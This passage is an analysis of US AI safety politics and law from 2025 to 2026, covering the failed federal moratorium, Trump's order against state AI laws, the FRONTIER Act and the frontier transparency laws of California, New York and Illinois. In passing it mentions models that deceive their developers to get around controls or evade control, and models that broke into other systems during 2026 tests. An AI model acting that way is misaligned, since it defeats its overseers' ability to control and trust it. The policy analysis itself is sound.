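Public concern has grown since then. In September 2026, 39% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since the series began that March (Lange 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). But people are often angry about AI for reasons other than dangerous models. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in early 2026 and again that summer. Opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

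Data centers also featured in major races before the 2026 midterm elections, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In Michigan, William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for the US House partly by appealing to fears about data centers, according to Common Dreams (2026). He also called for a pause in developing AI models. But neighbors often oppose a data center because of energy costs or local disruption, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they want officials to test or block a model.

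Rules for frontier models have not clearly decided any well-known race, including those involving Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Voters who care about AI also lack an obvious party to support. Labow found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach.

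### Majority support and weak laws

Most Americans want stricter rules than legislators have passed, and each reading of the defeats can explain why.

The gap fits the blockage reading most naturally, since a governor can veto a law that most people favor only mildly without losing many votes. But reluctant legislators are protected by weak public interest too. California's legislators faced no obvious backlash for dropping the legal duty to prevent harm in 2025, so we can't conclude from the polls that Newsom was the only obstacle. If the blockage reading is right, a veto should become politically riskier as more people base their votes on the issue.

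The polls matter less if SB 1047 failed because it was a poor bill, since respondents judged a few sentences about it and not the drafting. Ball could accept that 62% of voters supported SB 1047 and still think it a bad bill. Developers and the public can also disagree about what would improve a bill. In AIPI's early August poll, only 17% of voters agreed with Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, while 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Still, public support on this scale should help a better-drafted bill pass.

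The polls count most strongly against the version of the unwillingness reading in which governments refuse to limit AI because voters do not want limits. They do not rule out that voters would reject limits that meant giving something up, because few of the questions involved losing anything definite, such as a product people use or a new job in their town. The Chamber's poll, though misleading, suggests that support can collapse when people believe a law will drive away jobs, and an official deciding on a strong bill would have to expect opponents to make that argument in the next campaign.

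## The federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has not passed a law limiting frontier models, but since 2025 Republican leaders and President Trump have tried several times to stop US states from enforcing their own. The best-known attempt ended on July 1, 2025, when the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. The vote is weaker evidence of American politicians' support for limiting AI companies than the margin suggests, because senators were deciding whether to block state rules and did not have to vote for any rule themselves.

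### How the moratorium failed

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House put the moratorium into a large budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, general laws that treat AI like other technology, and criminal laws. It would not have replaced the suspended state rules with federal ones.

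The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. The vote shows little about members' views on AI, because the bill also covered taxes, health care and immigration enforcement. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

The moratorium was part of Trump's domestic agenda and would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures, according to *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (Tene, 2025). Large technology companies lobbied for it. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was its main champion in the Senate.

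Cruz could not copy the House text. Under the Byrd Rule, budget bills that avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement can contain only provisions that are mainly about the budget, and a ban on state laws is not mainly about the budget. So he made the ban a condition of a federal grant. States that wanted more money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them, would have to observe a "temporary pause" on their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided that this version complied, as Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, explains.

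The change made the moratorium optional, at least formally, because a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money. Senators disagreed about the amount. Cruz's office said the condition applied only to a new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording could endanger grants from the whole $42 billion program.

By then the opposition included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also objected, arguing that AI was advancing too quickly for a ten-year freeze.

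Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. Tennessee has a large music industry and a 2024 law that protects artists from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some of these laws. But a law was exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a company could have challenged nearly any law that burdened it. Child safety groups and other opponents criticized the deal, and Blackburn abandoned it within about a day.

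She then joined Cantwell, Susan Collins of Maine and Ed Markey of Massachusetts in proposing to strike the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted at around 4:30 in the morning, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), a statement by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

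### What the 99 to 1 vote shows

Tene noted that Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium. Cruz had not changed his mind about state AI laws, however. A photograph in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) shows him standing beside Trump in the Oval Office five months later, at the signing of an order against those laws.

Cruz had little reason to vote to keep the moratorium. Once Blackburn had left, his side was going to lose, and voting with it would only have let opponents advertise that he had sided with technology companies against children. Many other Republicans were probably in the same position. The 47 members of the Democratic caucus needed four Republicans to reach 51 votes, so the result could have been 99 to 1 even if the Senate was almost evenly divided on the moratorium.

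Even the senators who really opposed the moratorium gave reasons that had little to do with frontier models. Blackburn talked about children and artists. She did not object to preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy first. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, wanted to let states experiment, which is an argument about the division of power between Washington and the states. A senator could hold that view and still hope that no state would regulate AI companies.

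The Senate vote left US states free to adopt any of the four degrees of restraint, from disclosure to a ban, but did not itself impose any restraint on developers. If the vote had been on a legal duty to prevent harm, senators who cared mainly about federalism would have had no reason to support it, and Cruz would have had strong reasons to oppose it.

The vote is still evidence against the strong claim that Congress will give AI companies whatever they ask for. The companies lost even though the president and the chairs of the relevant committees were on their side. The vote also mattered in practice, because Newsom signed SB 53 three months later and California could not have enforced it under the House text.

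But most bills in Congress fail, including bills to override state laws. Anyone who dismisses the failure of federal safety bills as ordinary gridlock can't consistently treat the moratorium's failure as proof of a desire to restrain AI.

### The defense bill and Trump's order

Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the Senate vote to keep working for preemption. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to stop US states from enforcing their AI laws.

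This time they hoped to use the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Few members want to vote against military pay, so leaders often attach measures that might fail alone. Trump publicly backed the idea, but members of both parties objected, and in early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for it. The final text left it out. Neither chamber held a recorded vote on the proposal, so this defeat is even weaker evidence of individual members' views than the one in July.

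Trump acted without Congress on December 11. His order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave federal agencies these main instructions:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge US state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state AI laws and make US states that have them ineligible for part of the BEAD money, as far as federal law allows.
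- Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their own grants. A US state that already had such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while it received the money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

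Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's use of AI, but made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. The child safety exemption addressed the complaint that had helped defeat the moratorium.

The order's weakness is that Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that could override state laws. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force can also argue that a state law violates the Constitution, but a judge has to agree.

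### What the administration has done under the order

The federal government has been slow to act on its threat to withhold money. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11, 2026, according to S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). The notice explaining the broadband condition was due the same month. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that Arielle Roth, who runs the agency in charge of the program, said at a House hearing on June 30 that there was still "no final decision" on the notice.

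About $20 billion, nearly half of the program's total, was pending. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat and co-sponsor of a bill to repeal the order, told Roth that Congress had never made this money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

In early September, the NTIA invited applications for part of the money, to serve locations that earlier rounds had missed (Roll Call, 2026, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*). It said further guidance on the rest would not come right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of the month, when senators from both parties pressed the agency for an answer (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

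In court, the administration has supported lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI. In April 2026 xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job. The act was much closer to the Virginia bill that Youngkin vetoed than to SB 1047. The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24 (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

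Three weeks later, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. The lawsuits may have hastened Colorado's retreat from the original act, but it was already under way. Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it, and the state's legislators postponed it in 2025, months before Trump's order.

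The FTC was almost four months late when it voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed the provisions in question, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

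xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people. In August the Justice Department filed a statement warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to suspend it, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored Minnesota (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). He relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether such laws are constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

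Neither case concerned frontier models, and the argument against Colorado is about discrimination, so it would not help against a law on catastrophic risk. A more relevant part of Trump's order told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Lawyers could use that argument against transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

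So far the order has not deterred many state legislators. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press in June that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans had sponsored some of them. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois safety law, dismissed the threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Her bill passed almost unanimously, so most Republicans in that legislature also supported it despite the order.

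### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), with two other members from each party, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal in the House. The 269-page draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require more of developers than the White House's phrase suggests.

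For three years, the draft would bar US states from regulating the development of AI models, but they could keep their laws on how people use the models. In return, the federal government would regulate the largest developers. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to serious incidents. The framework would also cover models the company used only internally, including the risk that a model might evade human oversight.

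The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reported. A month-long violation could therefore cost about $30 million, while New York caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. The draft also required companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

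Trahan's office published a document listing some of the state laws that the draft would displace, including California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on labeling AI-generated content. The document described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that federal versions of their requirements would replace them and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal versions. Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

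House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labor unions and consumer groups opposed it, and key Republicans criticized it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would replace the minimum protections states now set with a federal maximum. His group had already been running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

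Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it was a bad bargain. A national standard, he said, "should protect at least as much as it preempts". People who wanted stricter rules were thus among the main obstacles to a bill that would have put the first binding federal duties on frontier developers. Because many critics objected for this reason, the draft's poor reception is weak evidence that politicians will not restrain AI.

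### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, sets out how it would work:

1. A model is covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Officials could change this threshold as technology develops.
2. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report safety incidents. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports.
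3. The very largest developers must also hire outside auditors that hold a federal license.
4. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the auditors, evaluate the incident reports and set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

Most of these provisions require disclosure, backed by audits, but the under secretary's power to set minimum requirements could take them further. If the under secretary required every framework to include particular safeguards against helping people build biological weapons, for example, developers would have a legal duty to prevent harm in at least that area. A less demanding official could require little more than a list of topics for each framework to cover. Either way, the developer would still decide when to release a model.

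Broadband Breakfast quotes the bill's narrower preemption clause, Section 9(b), which would stop US states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The clause would not preempt general laws or rules for people who use AI.

Taken literally, those three areas do not include a legal duty to prevent harm, so California might still be able to pass a bill like SB 1047. But SB 1047 combined that duty with requirements for published protocols, yearly audits and incident reports, all of which would fall within the forbidden areas. A developer would probably argue that the duty could not remain in force without them, and a court would have to decide.

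The House referred the bill to two committees. Four of its six sponsors sit on one of them, Energy and Commerce, which gave it a better start than most bills. It had not passed by early December 2026, when its sponsors were rewriting it so that it would not override stronger state laws. If it lapses in January, they will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

Over 18 months, proposals to preempt state AI laws came to include federal limits on AI. In 2025 supporters of preemption offered no such limits in exchange. By the following summer the main House proposal contained safety frameworks, audits and a federal overseer, and in September senators were discussing a draft that combined preemption with a power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported. AI had also become more capable and more frightening, so the defeat of the moratorium does not fully explain the change. But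 if the Senate had approved the moratorium, companies would already have had what they wanted from Congress and much less reason to accept federal rules.

### One national rule or none

People who support AI regulation can also have reasons to want a single national rule. A developer releases the same model across the country, so the strictest large state can in effect decide which models people in other states get, even though they cannot vote for its legislators. A catastrophe would also cross state borders. Even a safety campaigner could accept OpenAI's argument that the federal government has more of the necessary experts.

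Trump's order focused more on cost, warning that "50 different regulatory regimes" would be hardest on start-ups. This is a fair concern about laws like Colorado's, which could apply to any small company that sells hiring software. The concern is weaker for frontier laws, which only three states had passed by early December 2026 and which exempt nearly every start-up.

Opponents of the moratorium replied that blocking state laws before a federal standard existed would leave AI without either. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC objected to stopping US states from regulating AI "especially with no federal rules in place". Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, even while companies were complaining about state rules and asking for a national one. There is therefore little reason to expect that it would fill the gap once the patchwork of state laws was gone, as supporters could argue. Suspending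 those laws would have removed much of the pressure on Congress to act.

A time limit reduces the danger of overriding state AI laws but doesn't remove it. The draft of June 2026 would have restored US states' powers after three years and imposed federal duties in the meantime. Under the moratorium, states would have had to wait until 2035, with no federal rules to replace their own.

Preemption also matters for the blockage reading because it could add a federal obstacle to the existing ones. Both houses of California's legislature could pass a bill imposing a legal duty to prevent harm, and the next governor could sign it, but the state would be unable to enforce that duty if Congress had barred states from requiring more than disclosure.

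## The transparency laws that passed instead

Three US state laws on frontier models are at stake in the fight over preemption: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. All three require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. None lets an official decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

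### The rules the three laws share

Legislators in New York and Illinois borrowed most of their wording from California, so the basic rules are nearly identical. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

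The laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Obernolte–Trahan draft later used the same thresholds. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 had not listed loss of control separately.

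Large developers have four main duties:

- Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it uses, whether outsiders check its work and how it protects unreleased model weights.
- Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, summarizing the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
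- Send officials a summary of the risks from models the company uses internally, normally every three months.
- Report critical safety incidents.

These laws require companies to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. If a company promises in its framework not to release a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, breaking that promise is illegal. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

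Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their model reports need only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. In California and New York, the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so these modest duties are hard to enforce against smaller ones. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue test because a small company can build a dangerous model. They were right about the gap, although the Chamber had also opposed SB 1047, which had no revenue test.

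### California's SB 53

A California developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Few events count as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's systems during a test, as several did in 2026, would probably not qualify unless it also deceived its developer or hurt someone. SB 1047's list was broader and included failures of important controls.

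The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. An employer may not stop them from warning the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger, or punish them for doing so, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The rules do not protect contractors, so an outside tester who reports a problem is more exposed than an employee who does.

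Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for counting as large. The bill was stricter until shortly before it passed. The Assembly committee's analysis lists what the sponsors gave up to reduce opposition, including independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million and protections for contractors.

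### New York's RAISE Act

The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have good reason to believe it happened. If the danger is imminent, they have 24 hours, as in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act does not require audits and has no section on whistleblowers.

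Its main addition is a permanent office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years and pay for its work. A company without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine it $1,000 a day.

This is much weaker than a license. A company must provide its names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the act does not let the office reject a company because its model is dangerous. The office can, however, write rules that require developers to report or publish more, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to that state's law.

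### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois is the only one of the three that requires audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

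But the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. A company could pass by faithfully following a vague framework. Latham & Watkins also warns that there may be few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and many safety researchers have never done a formal audit.

The Illinois law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Its whistleblower rules resemble California's, and its penalties match New York's. Registration starts in 2027, but developers do not have to publish a framework until 2028.

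### What survived from SB 1047

The table shows which of SB 1047's duties each law kept, weakened or dropped, and what it added.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept, from 2028 |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
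| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Protect models against theft | Yes | Weakened: describe security and follow the description | Weakened, as in California | Weakened, as in California |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Yes, with records that let others repeat the tests | Weakened: describe the method and summarize results | Weakened, as in California | Weakened, as in California |
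| Hire an outside auditor | Every year | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, from 2028 |
| Report incidents | Within 72 hours | Weakened: 15 days, fewer kinds of incident | Weakened: 72 hours, fewer kinds of incident | Weakened, as in New York |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Weakened: only employees who handle these risks | Dropped | Weakened, as in California |
| Pay civil penalties | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Lower limit of $1 million, but no harm needed | Lower limits of $1 million, then $3 million, but no harm needed | As in New York |
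| Check the customers of large computing clusters | Yes | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Publish a report with each new model | No | Added | Added | Added |
| Report regularly on risks from internal use | No | Added | Added | Added |
| Register with officials | No | No | Added, every two years | Added, every year |

The provisions of SB 1047 that survived mostly concern information, while those that legislators dropped mostly concern what a developer must do about a danger. Civil penalties are an exception, because SB 53 allows them before any harm occurs. SB 53 therefore lets California's attorney general seek a small fine earlier than SB 1047 would have, but it omits SB 1047's larger penalties and the express power to ask a judge to stop a release.

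### How New York lost its bar on dangerous releases

The legislature's June 2025 version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* was much closer to SB 1047. It required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model, and prohibited them from deploying one that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deploying included a company's own internal use of the model. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties up to ten times as large as those in the final act.

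Hochul insisted on a rewrite that removed all of this. The chapter amendment repealed the article that the legislature had passed and replaced it with a new one. Legislators still wrote in the introductory findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", a phrase SB 53 also contains, but those findings do not bind developers.

The June version also had a broader list of reportable incidents. Theft of model weights, failure of important controls, or a model acting on its own would have counted if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. That definition could have covered the 2026 break-ins.

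The final act is stricter than the June version in a few places. It lowers the threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. It also adds a specialized state office and requires developers to publish a report with each model and tell the state about risks from internal use. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* as introduced had a section on employees' rights that protected whistleblowers, but the legislature had removed it by the June vote, before Hochul became involved.

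Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection had merit because the bill did not say how much risk was unreasonable. A company could have tested a model for months and still not known whether a court would agree with its judgment of the risk.

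The vagueness of the standard does not explain why Hochul removed the prohibition altogether. Courts already apply standards of reasonableness in negligence cases, and the new office could have written guidance on what the standard meant for AI. The memorandum gives some support to the view that she objected to the bill's quality, but a governor who objected only to the drafting would probably have tried to repair the clause. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

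### If a developer knowingly releases a dangerous model

Suppose a large developer finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a deadly virus, and that its safeguards often fail to prevent this. It publishes the finding in full and releases the model the same day. The laws and bills would treat the release as follows:

| Law or bill | Is the release illegal? | What can officials do under it? |
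|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Ask a judge to forbid the release |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Ask a judge to forbid the release, and seek up to $10 million |
| SB 53 | Only if it breaks the company's own framework | Seek up to $1 million afterwards |
| RAISE Act in its final form | Only if it breaks the company's own framework | Seek up to $1 million afterwards, or $3 million for a later violation |
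| SB 315 | Only if it breaks the company's own framework, from 2028 | Seek the same penalties as in New York |

None of the three laws in the lower half of the table would stop the release. If the company's framework promises to hold back such a model, releasing it breaks the law, and the company may have to pay a penalty. If the framework says only that executives will weigh the risks against the benefits, the company has probably complied. The company could also weaken a strict framework on the morning of the release and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. An auditor in Illinois might criticize the decision, but perhaps only months later.

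SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would not have guaranteed a better result, because people could have copied an open-weight model before any court hearing.

A company is unlikely to behave this brazenly, partly because of the transparency laws. A published warning that a model can help people make a deadly virus would alarm customers and insurers, and victims could later use it in court to show that the company knew of the danger. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not block such lawsuits, because they leave developers' duties under other laws in place. Officials could also look for another law that lets them act faster.

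More likely, a company would find worrying but ambiguous results and call the remaining risk acceptable. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but California and New York exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could therefore be badly wrong without violating this rule, and its public report would reassure people.

Companies seem to want to decide for themselves whether to hold back a model. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not commit to automatically holding back models that had not passed independent safety tests, according to a Taiwanese news report, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). A company might refuse to promise this even if it expected to hold back such a model, since some tests will be poor. But without a law, the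 public depends on the company's judgment about which tests to take seriously.

### The record so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with any record of compliance, and that record covers less than a year. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, but in its earlier letter supporting the bill, it wrote that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed similar practices. Published frameworks are therefore weak evidence that the law changed what leading developers do. Stronger evidence would be a company keeping an expensive promise that it would have dropped without the law.

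The best-known alleged breach came in February 2026. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving or undermining the people in charge of it. OpenAI said it had complied, because those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

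The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow their own rules. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI meant by a sentence it had written, and a company can avoid such disputes by promising less. A careful developer with a precise, demanding framework takes on more legal risk than a careless one with a vague framework. Fear of public embarrassment may discourage vagueness, since a vague framework looks bad beside a competitor's detailed one.

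Nobody outside government can count the incidents developers have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, partly because they could reveal weaknesses to attackers. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous totals each year, starting in 2027. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first annual report is due in 2028.

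No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, and officials in New York and Illinois cannot yet seek penalties under their own states' laws. A year without known penalties in California could mean that companies complied, that the law requires little of them, or that officials did not look hard for violations.

New York has been preparing to enforce its law. In September, the state announced the first full-time hire for its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration website on November 10. Developers have until January 1 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Hochul also launched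 a $55 million research center at Binghamton University. 張 wrote that the center will independently evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Its head, Cristy Phillips, had been special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit will also handle chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users, digital scams and intimate images made with AI. These cases have identifiable victims, so they may well take more of its time than catastrophic risks that have not yet caused harm.

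### First step or substitute?

Supporters of transparency laws see them as a first step toward stronger regulation. They argue that the laws make voluntary promises enforceable and help officials learn enough about AI to write better rules later. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A shared legal minimum makes that harder, because no company can gain an advantage by disclosing nothing.

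The argument about learning is more convincing than the one about promises, because companies can rewrite their promises more easily than they can undo what officials have learned. An official who has read several years of risk assessments will be better at recognizing a bad one, and a government that wants to block a dangerous model will need such people. States could also pool what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

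The order of events gives this view some support. Nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois passed a law that added audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from developers' own reports to independent verification. Newsom and Hochul have since raised the possibility of emergency shutdowns. If disclosure laws had satisfied politicians, these governors would probably have lost interest in the subject. But AI systems also became more alarming in 2026, so the governors might have wanted stronger powers even without the earlier laws.

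The opposing view is that disclosure takes the place of binding limits. A legislator who has voted for an "AI safety law" can tell voters that the problem has been dealt with, and most voters will not read the law. Companies can then argue that officials should wait for results before adding requirements. Federal preemption could also make these first requirements the upper limit, as Brad Carson warned about the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Companies' support for these laws fits this view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they dislike having to follow different rules in each state.

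The three laws are also weaker evidence of a growing movement than they seem, because legislators in New York and Illinois started from California's text. Copying it made their bills easier to pass but also carried over California's omissions. All three governors accepted nearly the same disclosure rules, and none has signed a bill imposing a legal duty to prevent catastrophic harm.

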